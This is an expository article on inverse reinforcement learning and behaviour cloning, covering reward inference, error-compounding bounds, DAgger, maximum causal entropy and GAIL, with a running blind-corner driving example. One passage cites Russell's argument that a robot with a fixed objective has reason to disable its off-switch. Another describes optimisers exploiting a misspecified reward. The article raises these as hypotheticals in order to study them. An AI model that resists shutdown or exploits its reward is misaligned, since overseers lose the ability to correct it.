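# Can Inverse Reinforcement Learning Recover What an Expert Wants? Reward Inference, Imitation and Safety

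## Copying an expert and inferring the expert's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical goal and a computer finds, by trial and error, behaviour that achieves it. In IRL, a computer receives a record of an expert's behaviour and searches for the goal that would explain it. The main alternative is imitation, which means learning to act as the expert does, with or without inferring a goal.

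A driver slows down before a blind corner, where a wall hides the side street. The driver may be afraid of hitting a child who runs out, or may want to avoid a fine, because a speed-limit sign stands at the same spot. Both motives produce the same braking on that road, but they can produce different behavior if the road changes. If the council knocks down the wall, only a driver avoiding a fine still brakes, and if it removes the sign instead, only a driver worried about a child does. Suppose a computer watched the driver who was worried about a child but learned to obey the sign. It would do well in every test on the old road, then take the blind corner fast once the sign was gone.

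Shimosaka, Kaneko and Nishi (2014) applied IRL to this habit in *Modeling risk anticipation and defensive driving on residential roads*. They fitted reward functions to real drivers on 20 km of residential roads, describing each stretch by features such as corners, barrier lines and speed limits. Where a corner and a speed limit coincide, the recording doesn't show which one the driver slowed for, though the timing sometimes gives a clue. In a drive that *Intersection Warning System for Occlusion Risks using Relational Local Dynamic Maps* (2023) reproduces, the driver slowed until most of the intersection was visible and then sped up again, which fits caution about hidden traffic better than obedience to a limit.

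### States, rewards and regret

A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the car's position and speed and how much of the side street the driver can see. An *action* is something the driver can do in that state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, including the chance that a pedestrian steps out. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

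A *reward function* gives every step a number that says how good the step is by the expert's lights. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, says how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. With γ = 0.9, a reward five steps away counts for 0.9⁵, or about 59% of its face value. The worth of a policy π is then its expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

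Here $r_0$ is the number that the reward function R assigns to the first step, $r_1$ is the number for the second, and so on. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all possible random outcomes.

*Regret* is the gap between J for the best possible policy and J for the policy in use, both computed with the expert's true reward. Suppose keeping speed at the corner saves two seconds, worth one point each, but has a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian. Hitting a pedestrian is worth −1,000 points. Without discounting, keeping speed is worth 2 − 10 = −8 and slowing is worth 0, so a policy that never slows has a regret of 8 at each such corner.

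The expert's *intent* includes more than any recording shows, such as what the expert would refuse to do but never had to refuse while being recorded. Most work on IRL formalises intent as a reward function.

### Two uses of the same recording

The simplest form of imitation is *behaviour cloning*. A programmer collects pairs of states and actions from the expert and trains a model to predict the action from the state, much as one would train a model to label photographs. The method needs no reward function and no knowledge of the dynamics. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it does not even need the expert to act sensibly. Its best-known weakness is that small errors can carry the model into states the expert never visited, where the errors grow.

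IRL starts from the same pairs and asks more of them. The computer takes a candidate reward function, works out how an expert with that reward would behave, and checks how probable this makes the recorded actions. It then moves towards candidates that make the record more probable. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the Alignment Forum, describe a Bayesian version, which amounts to

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R)\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

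where $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the recorded states and actions, and P(R) is how plausible the reward seemed beforehand. Once a reward is in hand, ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for it, on the old road or on a new one. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, put the contrast as one between how an expert solves a task and why the expert behaves that way.

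The difficulty is in specifying the term $P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$, which requires a researcher to assume how a reward turns into actions. This assumption is called the *behavioural model*.

### Three models of the expert

Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models. The oldest assumes the expert is *optimal*, meaning the expert always picks an action with the highest value.

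People make mistakes, so many algorithms assume a *Boltzmann-rational* expert instead, who picks better actions more often without always picking the best. The probabilities follow the softmax formula:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. β sets how reliably the expert chooses the best action. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows the expert gets closer to always choosing the best action. At the corner above, $Q^*$ is 8 points higher for slowing than for keeping speed, so the driver slows 69% of the time with β = 0.1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.5.

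An observer has to run this calculation backwards, and the answer depends on the observer's model of the driver. Suppose the observer sees the driver slow 69% of the time and already knows the 1% risk and how much the driver values the two seconds. If the observer assumes β = 0.1, the inferred penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 points. If the observer assumes β = 0.5, the same behavior implies a penalty of 360. An observer who assumes the driver is optimal infers a penalty of 200, because an optimal driver mixes two actions only when they are equally good.

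*Maximum causal entropy* (MCE) is the last of the three. An MCE expert maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability:

$$J^{\text{MCE}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[(r_0 + \alpha H_0) + \gamma (r_1 + \alpha H_1) + \gamma^2 (r_2 + \alpha H_2) + \dots\right]$$

$H_0$, $H_1$ and so on are the entropies of the successive choices, and α is the weight of the bonus. Entropy is zero when the expert is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. For a single decision, this gives the Boltzmann formula again, with β = 1/α. Over several decisions, the two models differ because an MCE expert also values having good options later. Suppose two streets lead to equally good journeys, but one offers a single way on and the other offers two. A Boltzmann-rational driver takes each street half the time. An MCE driver with α = 1 and almost no discounting takes the second street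 about two-thirds of the time. Skalse and Abate defend the model with the example of a traveller who sometimes makes mistakes, and so prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes that a single mistake could ruin.

### Origins, and two purposes

The economists Rawat and Rust trace their field's methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices to work of the 1970s and 1980s, before computer scientists took up the problem. They show that the two fields independently arrived at much the same softmax formulas. In machine learning the problem goes back to Stuart Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Ng and Russell presented the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to recover the reward so that a machine could acquire a skill from it, and so that a scientist could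 find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They also ran into the central difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions makes any given policy optimal. They chose among these by a rule of thumb, preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gives driving as the typical application, because it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one aim against another.

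In an essay for the online magazine Edge, Russell later proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values. The essay's example is a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about how desirable coffee is, and in what circumstances. Steinhardt and Evans note that this would eventually involve artificial agents far more powerful than any human, acting on values that nobody ever observes directly.

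Skalse and Abate distinguish these aims, which set different standards for the inferred reward. If IRL is used only for imitation, the reward need not match what the expert wants as long as it helps produce a good imitation, but if the purpose is to learn what a person wants, the reward has to be as faithful as possible. For example, a reward that penalises speed near walls may reproduce a careful driver's behaviour perfectly on a street full of walls, which is enough for an engineer who wants a car for that street. But it misrepresents what the driver wants, and the error would show if a child ran across an open square, where the reward doesn't penalise speed. A close match between the learned behaviour and the expert's on the recorded roads is therefore good evidence of successful imitation but much weaker evidence about intent.

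### Where researchers disagree

The argument for learning the reward is that it still applies when circumstances change. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy for one road covers only the states of that road, whereas a reward can be used to derive a policy for any road whose dynamics are known. Rawat and Rust make the same case for economics, arguing that a model of preferences allows predictions about a tax or rule with no close precedent. The argument assumes that the learned reward is correct, and a mistaken one would transfer just as readily.

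Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot determine which reward is right without assumptions about the person. A driver who slows for pedestrians may want to avoid hitting them and plan well, but the same behaviour is consistent with wanting to hit them and always choosing the worst way to do it. We reject the second explanation because of what we already believe about people. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a general preference for simpler explanations is not enough to rule it out.

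Others accept this and try to supply the missing assumptions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest treating human errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly, an approach called resource rationality. They think it may narrow the possibilities where assuming simplicity does not. Such a model could also allow for ignorance. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone who wants a drink walks to a café that has already closed, and an IRL program that assumes the person has full knowledge infers a fondness for walking. Skalse and Abate expect better models to help but always to contain some error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They think the useful question is how large an error in the inferred reward can result from a small error in the model.

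Copying an expert can require assumptions about intent, just as inferring motives can, although a copy has no reward to pursue to extremes. *Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations* (Parashar, Cosgun and colleagues, 2018) learns directly from demonstrations because doing so places no "limiting assumptions" on the behaviour. The researchers had 24 people drive a simulator past a parked van or truck, from behind which a pedestrian walked out in 30% of runs. Drivers began to steer away 36 to 40 metres before the vehicle on one-way roads, but only 13 to 16 metres before it with oncoming traffic. The researchers combined these patterns into speed and position limits for several vehicles in a row, and judged by eye that the limits were sound. The method failed when vehicles overlapped heavily. The rule of keeping one's distance could leave the car stuck,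 because the demonstrations with a single vehicle had not shown how a driver balances caution against the wish to get past. The researchers also had to make assumptions about intent. All but one of the drivers hit the pedestrian at least once, and the researchers trained only on the drives without an accident, which they assumed showed what the drivers meant to do.

Russell's answer is that the machine should remain unsure of what humans want and keep learning. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Slides from a Russell talk, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the safety argument. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off-switch,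 while a robot unsure of the human's objective has a reason to leave the switch alone, since the human will use it only when that serves the human's objective.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled reward inference as a game between a human, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which does not. Both receive the human's reward, so a robot that sees its owner wants coffee tries to get it for the owner, not for itself. They proved that expert behaviour is not, in general, the best way to teach the robot. In their navigation example, the map has two spots of high reward. An expert goes to one and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map, whereas a human trying to teach visits both and gives up some reward to do so. The robot can also ask questions as well as watch. The approach reduces the risk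 of a confident mistake, but the robot still needs a model of human behaviour to interpret what the human does, and that model may be wrong.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue, against all these positions, that what a person wants may not be a reward function. A reward function scores one step at a time, so it can express the wish to keep a promise only if the state includes a record of the promise. People also hold values that they cannot put on a single scale. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them, and a reward function cannot represent that. Intentions may also be more like partial plans than scores.

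Scoring whole histories instead of single steps would account for the promise, but it makes inference harder. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, a score of one for exactly that sequence and zero for any other will always explain the purchases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list other formalisms that keep more structure, including temporal logics, which can state requirements about the order of events, and rewards with several separate components. They regard reward learning as unsuitable beyond narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values against each other. Slowing for a corner is probably such a task, at least while only a few seconds and a small risk are at stake. The objection is stronger against Russell's larger proposal to learn human values as a whole.

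## What matching an expert's behaviour guarantees

Behaviour cloning avoids much of this dispute because it copies a driver's actions without needing a theory of how the driver's wishes produce them. An engineer who uses it doesn't have to decide whether those wishes form a reward function, or whether a driver who slows 69% of the time is careless or nearly indifferent.

### The safety case for copying

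A program that optimises a slightly wrong reward often ends up where the reward is most mistaken, because that is where the highest score lies. For example, the reward in the first section, which penalises speed near walls, would let a car race across an open square. A program that imitates the drivers well would cross the square as they did, provided the recorded drives include squares. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that imitation learning generally does not aim to outperform the expert. That is a drawback in a chess program, but in a car it also rules out strategies that no driver would have tried.

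The argument has an exact form. Take every event that could happen on a drive, and compare its probability when the copy drives with its probability when the expert drives. Let Δ be the largest difference, which statisticians call the total variation distance. Then for any event E,

$$P_{\text{copy}}(E) \le P_{\text{expert}}(E) + \Delta$$

E can be a collision, a splashed cyclist or a frightened horse, and the guarantee holds without anyone listing these events in advance. A hand-written reward gives no such guarantee for events its author forgot.

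How much protection this gives depends on Δ. Suppose the expert hits a pedestrian once in 100,000 drives and Δ is 0.001, so that no event's probability differs between the expert and the copy by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The bound then allows the copy to hit a pedestrian in 101 of every 100,000 drives, about a hundred times the expert's rate, even if the copy is excellent by ordinary standards.

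### How errors compound

Standard supervised learning assumes that a prediction has no effect on the next example. This assumption fails when a learner imitates a driver, because a steering error changes the next view of the road. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can therefore compound, and they proved a bound on regret that grows with the square of the task's length.

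The bound takes a few lines to derive if the expert always acts the same way in a given state. Let the task have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the copy picks the wrong action at step t of one of the expert's own drives, and let ε be the average over all steps. Until its first error, the copy is on a path the expert would have taken, so the probability that the first error comes at step t is at most $\varepsilon_t$. In the worst case the copy then pays the full cost at every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. Therefore

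$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\, T = T^2\varepsilon$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the expected loss would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that losses can grow this fast. Suppose a copy errs at the first step of one 100-step drive in ten and never errs again on the expert's path. Its average error rate is 0.1%. If the first error puts the car in a ditch, a tenth of drives lose all 100 steps, and the average loss is exactly 10 steps. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the drive, the average loss is about 4.9 steps.

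Many mistakes are easier to recover from than ending up in a ditch. Ross and colleagues write u for the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A copy with error rate ε then loses at most uTε, which is 0.5 in the running example if u is 5. But here ε is the error rate in the states that the copy reaches, and ordinary recordings contain only the states that the expert reaches.

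Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing data. It trains a copy on the expert's recordings, lets the copy act, and has the expert give the right action for each state the copy reached. It adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new copy and repeats. In the early rounds the expert can take control part of the time, so that a poor copy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one copy has an extra cost of about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the lowest error rate that any single candidate policy achieves on the states collected.

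Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a human expert steering. Plain cloning did not improve as they added laps, because the expert's laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of data, the copy never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of getting free. The benefit was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where DAgger raised the share of correctly read letters from 83.6% to 85.5%. An earlier mistake in that task changes only a small part of the next input, so the smaller benefit fits the explanation that errors compound through the states they lead to.

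Falling off a track in a game does no harm. Using DAgger for real driving would mean either letting a partly trained imitator make dangerous mistakes on the road or training it in a sufficiently realistic simulator.

### When a longer task is no harder

The square of the task's length was a standard argument against plain cloning until Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a common form of the method avoids it. They analysed cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which trains the copy to make the whole record as probable as possible and so penalises it heavily for giving an action of the expert's a tiny probability. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the expert's policy is among the |Π| candidates, and n recordings are available. Let R be the range of the total reward for one run. With 95% probability,

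$$J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) - J(\pi_{\text{copy}}) \le \frac{8R \log(40\,|\Pi|)}{n}$$

The bound does not depend explicitly on the length of the task. With a million candidate policies, it is about 140R/n, where n is the number of recordings, so 1,400 recordings keep the loss below a tenth of R whether a drive has 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof counts drives in which the copy and the expert ever disagree, rather than individual wrong steps. Both follow the same path until they first disagree, so a disagreement is equally likely whichever of them is driving. Moving from the expert's states to the copy's therefore adds nothing to the error. The T²ε bound remains correct, but ε, the error rate per step, can fall as tasks get longer if one rule governs every step, because a longer recording gives more evidence about that rule.

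For the loss not to grow with the task's length, R must not grow with it either, as when the only reward is a point for arriving safely. If every step carries its own reward, the loss grows in proportion to the length. If the copy uses a separate rule for each step, the loss grows by another factor of T. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length. The expert need not be good, because the loss is measured only against what the expert earns. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. The loss did not grow with length in either, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly.

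The bound also shows how many recordings a safety guarantee of this kind would require. If a drive earns one point when it hits nobody and zero otherwise, R is 1. With a million candidate policies, the formula then requires 14 million recordings to guarantee at most one extra collision per 100,000 drives. Fewer may be enough in practice, but evaluating average reward on a few thousand drives could not confirm that.

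### Continuous actions

The argument from first disagreements fails when an action, such as a steering angle, can take any value. A copy that steers 10.01 degrees where the expert steered 10 has already disagreed, so even a very good copy disagrees with the expert on almost every drive. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) examines how large such small errors can become.

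They studied systems in which the effect of a small disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody intervenes and when the expert is in control. They proved that small errors can still do harm in some of these systems, where any smooth and deterministic copy of the expert makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error that grows by 5% a step is about 131 times as large after 100 steps.

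The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilise that expert's system but destabilise the other, and there are too few recordings to show which system is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would imitate the expert badly because the expert makes corrections. An accurate copy must follow some pattern of correction, and that pattern amplifies errors in one of the two systems. In a simulation of a hard case of this kind, random inputs caused larger errors than the learned policies at first and smaller ones later.

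Learning a reward does not by itself prevent errors from growing exponentially. The result of Simchowitz and colleagues applies to any method, including IRL, that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. They also proved that if the system is unstable to begin with, no method of any kind can avoid exponential growth from recordings alone. Different data can prevent this growth, as can a different kind of policy if the system is stable. Cloning works if the expert's drives are varied enough to include situations near the usual path, and a method that is allowed to try actions in the environment can discover its errors.

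Another option is *action chunking*, in which the copy plans several actions from one observation and carries them out without looking again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and exploratory data as remedies for exponential growth in error. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested the usual explanations on 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A person's action was easiest to predict from what was visible ten steps earlier. A copy that chose each action from an older observation did as well as one that used chunks. In other settings chunking also helped by combining predictions made from observations of different ages, much as averaging several models does. In traffic, both techniques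 would make a car react late to a child who has just stepped out, because the car acts on an old view.

The theorem shows that hard systems exist, but the walker that Foster and colleagues tested was evidently not one of them, although its actions were continuous. Newer measurements suggest that amplification is still common. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked small errors from individual states, both with action chunks and with a new decision at each step. Few states were clearly stable, and errors often grew where their growth rate could be determined. The study concludes that engineers who want a copy to recover from errors should explicitly train it to do so. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the robot meets.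 It also reports that cloning from human demonstrations has solved tasks on which the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison failed.

### Matching features

Many methods that learn a reward use it only as a means of matching behaviour. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane. Write φ(s) for the list of features, each between 0 and 1, and w for the list of weights, whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy are its expected discounted feature totals:

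$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi(s_0) + \gamma\,\phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\phi(s_2) + \dots\right]$$

The policy's expected reward is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the copy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its reward is within ε of the expert's too, because

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_{\text{expert}})| \le \lVert w\rVert_2\, \lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_{\text{expert}})\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

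This holds for every permitted choice of w, so the engineer never needs to find the true one.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls below ε. A mixture of these policies, with one drawn at random at the start of each run, then comes within ε of the expert. The number of recordings needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. With ten features and γ = 0.9, about 12,000 recordings are enough to come within a tenth of the largest possible reward with 95% probability.

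Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward. The Arbital essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the procedure to a contest in which one program learns to distinguish the expert from the policies found so far, and another searches for a policy that the first can't distinguish from the expert. The "reward" in each round is the first program's test for telling the expert from those policies.

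The guarantee fails when the expert cares about something that the features leave out. Suppose a route has ten blind corners and ten open stretches, and slowing down at any of them adds two seconds. On average the expert slows at nine of the corners and one of the stretches. An engineer chooses a single feature, the number of times the car slows. A policy that slows at one corner and nine stretches matches the expert on this feature and takes the same time. If taking a corner without slowing has a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian, as in the earlier example, the expert hits 0.01 pedestrians per drive on average and the matching policy hits 0.09. Each pedestrian hit loses 1,000 points, so the matching policy scores 80 points lower per drive on average. Abbeel and Ng proved that performance degrades in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features miss. That is reassuring when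 the missing part is small, but here it is the 1,000-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

### Maximum causal entropy, step by step

Many policies can match the same feature totals, and the maximum causal entropy method chooses the most random of them. In the example with one feature, this policy slows at each of the 20 places with probability one half. On average, it keeps its speed at five blind corners per drive and hits 0.05 pedestrians.

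Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the method as a constrained optimisation. The aim is to maximise the entropy of the policy's choices on condition that its feature totals equal the expert's. The standard technique is to attach a multiplier to each condition, which acts as a price for missing it. These multipliers, written θ, turn out to be the weights of a reward function θ·φ(s,a), where the features may now depend on the action too. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the algorithm repeats three steps:

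1. Work backwards from the end of the task to find the policy for the current weights. The value of an action is $Q_t(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s')]$, the value of a state is $V_t(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$, and the policy is $\pi_t(a\mid s) = \exp(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s))$.
2. Run this policy forwards from the starting states to find its expected feature totals, $\mu_\theta$.
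3. Move the weights by a small step c towards the expert's totals: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,(\mu_{\text{expert}} - \mu_\theta)$.

The difference in step 3, the expert's feature counts minus the model's, is also the gradient of the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. The same procedure therefore finds the weights that make the recorded actions most probable, and it stops when the feature counts match.

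Suppose the engineer now uses two features, slowing at a blind corner and slowing on an open stretch. With both weights at zero, the model slows at five of the ten corners and on five of the ten stretches. The gradient is the expert's count minus the model's, which is 9 − 5 = +4 for corners and 1 − 5 = −4 for stretches. A step of c = 0.1 moves the weights to 0.4 and −0.4, and the model then slows at about six corners and on about four stretches. The weights settle near 2.2 and −2.2, where the model slows at nine corners and on one stretch, as the expert does.

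The new weights reproduce the expert's behaviour but don't account for pedestrians. The same reward would make the car slow at every blind corner on a private road with no people. Gleave and Toyer observe that rewards consistent with the same demonstrations can lead to different optimal behaviour, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

Using causal entropy matters for safety. An older version of the method maximises the entropy of whole journeys, which includes randomness in the world as well as in the driver's choices. In a world with chance events, that version favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the driver's choices, given what has happened so far. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the causal method to very large populations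 of interacting agents. There, too, the method selects a policy that matches features and gives the reward only implicitly.

### Matching without chosen features

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, dispensed with the list of features. Their method, GAIL, trains a classifier to tell the expert's pairs of states and actions from the copy's, while reinforcement learning trains the copy to pass for the expert. If D(s,a) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the copy, the two solve

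$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{expert}}}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where H is the causal entropy of the copy's policy and λ is its weight.

If the match is perfect, the copy visits each state and takes each action there as often as the expert does. It therefore earns the same under any reward that scores single steps, including a reward for a feature no engineer thought of, as long as the recorded state contains it. In the example, a classifier with the road in its input would quickly distinguish the expert from a copy that slows on open stretches and not at corners.

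GAIL also lets the copy practise in the states that its own errors lead to, so the theorems about learning from recordings alone do not apply to it. However, it needs a simulator or a safe place to practise. When the copy matches the expert perfectly, the classifier can only guess, so D is one half everywhere and the "reward" it supplies is the same for every action. An engineer who moves the car to a new road therefore has only the policy to reuse. Adversarial IRL, a later variant, is designed to keep a reward that transfers.

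### The right action for the wrong reason

A copy can also match the expert by relying on the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera's view includes the dashboard, the copy can predict braking far more easily from the light than from the pedestrian who made the driver brake. When the copy drives, the light comes on only after the car has started to brake, so the copy never brakes. If the engineer covers the dashboard, the copy has to rely on seeing the pedestrian, and it drives better.

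Ordinary accuracy does not reveal the fault. Suppose a drive has 100 steps and the driver brakes once, for 20 steps. A program that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only when the braking starts and when it stops, so it is 98% accurate on the recording, but it never brakes when it drives the car itself.

The researchers reproduced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the copy's input, for instance as a number on the screen of an Atari game. The copies predicted the expert's actions about as well as before, or better, but played worse. The researchers also cite driving results in which a program that used past frames predicted held-out recordings better than one that used only the current frame, but averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4 for the other program.

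They train a single network that can act on any subset of the possible causes, then find the right subset by trying several in the environment or by asking the expert about states in which the subsets disagree. DAgger can also help because it too uses information from outside the original recording, namely the expert's labels for states in which a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off.

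The opposite problem arises when the expert perceives something that the learner cannot. Suppose a driver hears a child behind the wall on 10% of passes and brakes on exactly those passes, but the recording has no sound. The best copy based on pictures alone brakes at random on 10% of passes. It brakes as often as the driver, but on 9% of all passes it fails to slow when a child is behind the wall. More silent recordings would not help. Ross and colleagues' Mario experiment had a milder form of this gap, since the expert was a planning program with access to the game's full internal state and the copy had only features of the screen.

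Inferring a reward does not restore the missing sound. Rawat and Rust explain that an expert who always makes the best choice appears to choose at random if an observer sees only part of what the expert sees. Economists who use these models usually interpret the randomness this way, whereas in IRL's Boltzmann-rational model it represents error. Both interpretations can produce the same softmax formula, but they have opposite implications for safety. A program may reasonably smooth out the driver's braking if it was an error, but if the driver heard a child, smoothing it out removes the most important thing the driver did.

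### What a perfect copy lacks

Even a perfect copy repeats the expert's faults. The driver in the earlier example keeps speed at one blind corner in ten, and so does the copy. If that is a slip, the inferred reward has an advantage, because a policy that maximises the weights 2.2 and −2.2 slows at all ten corners. But this assumes that the driver meant to slow every time. If the driver could see through a gap in the wall at the tenth corner, there was nothing to correct. Copying requires no theory of the expert unless the aim is to improve on the recorded behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe methods that reduce a flawed expert's influence during training, and these too need some way to judge how reliable the expert is.

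The length of the task also matters again when the learner tries to copy what the expert meant to do and not the slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an expert who follows a good policy but has a fixed chance of doing something else at each step. They proved that the number of recordings needed to learn the good policy from recordings alone can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works. With a 5% chance of a slip at each step, fewer than 1% of 100-step recordings are free of slips, and doubling the length multiplies the recordings needed by about 170. If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert about states the learner reaches, the number grows only with the square of the length. In experiments on sums and school mathematics, language models trained this way clearly outperformed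 plain cloning when the expert was noisy.

A perfect match also doesn't determine what the copy does in states the expert never visited. The inequality that opened the safety case compares the copy and the expert in the same environment, so it no longer applies if the council removes the speed-limit sign from the first section's blind corner. Two copies can agree with the expert in every recorded state, and so have an imitation error of zero, yet one may brake at the altered corner while the other speeds through.

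Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis expect a trained network to handle new situations that resemble the recorded ones, and even to manage problems larger than the expert could. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that slight changes in the environment will probably make a copied policy unusable but leave the reward intact. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) argue that average scores conceal the problem, since a program can score well by repeating memorised actions. They propose measuring how far conditions can move from those in training before performance drops below a set level. They want programs that break demonstrations into reusable skills and recombine them, but warn that such programs may discover harmful behaviour that nobody demonstrated, which copying was supposed to prevent.

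## Theorems on a rational expert: what perfect data leave undecided

The case for learning a reward is strongest where a copied policy gives no guidance, as at the blind corner once the council has removed the sign. Whether a learned reward does better there depends on how much behaviour can reveal about the expert's reward. Suppose the observer knows the dynamics and has unlimited recordings, which give the exact probability of every action in every state the expert visits. Suppose too that the behavioural model is correct, including the value of β or α. (The next section covers the errors a wrong model causes.) A reward is *identifiable* if this observer could single it out. In general the observer can only narrow the candidates to the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward that explains the behaviour equally well.

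### Two changes that behaviour does not reveal

*Potential shaping* moves reward from one time to another. Choose a function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for every step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Over a whole drive, the additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀). The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step's addition is discounted by γ, so it contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. Later steps cancel in the same way. The remaining −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the drive began, so it is the same for every policy. With γ = 0.9, a driver who earns 10 points for reaching home behaves exactly like one who earns 9 for entering the home street, earns nothing for then reaching home, and loses 10 for driving back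 out. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the dynamics.

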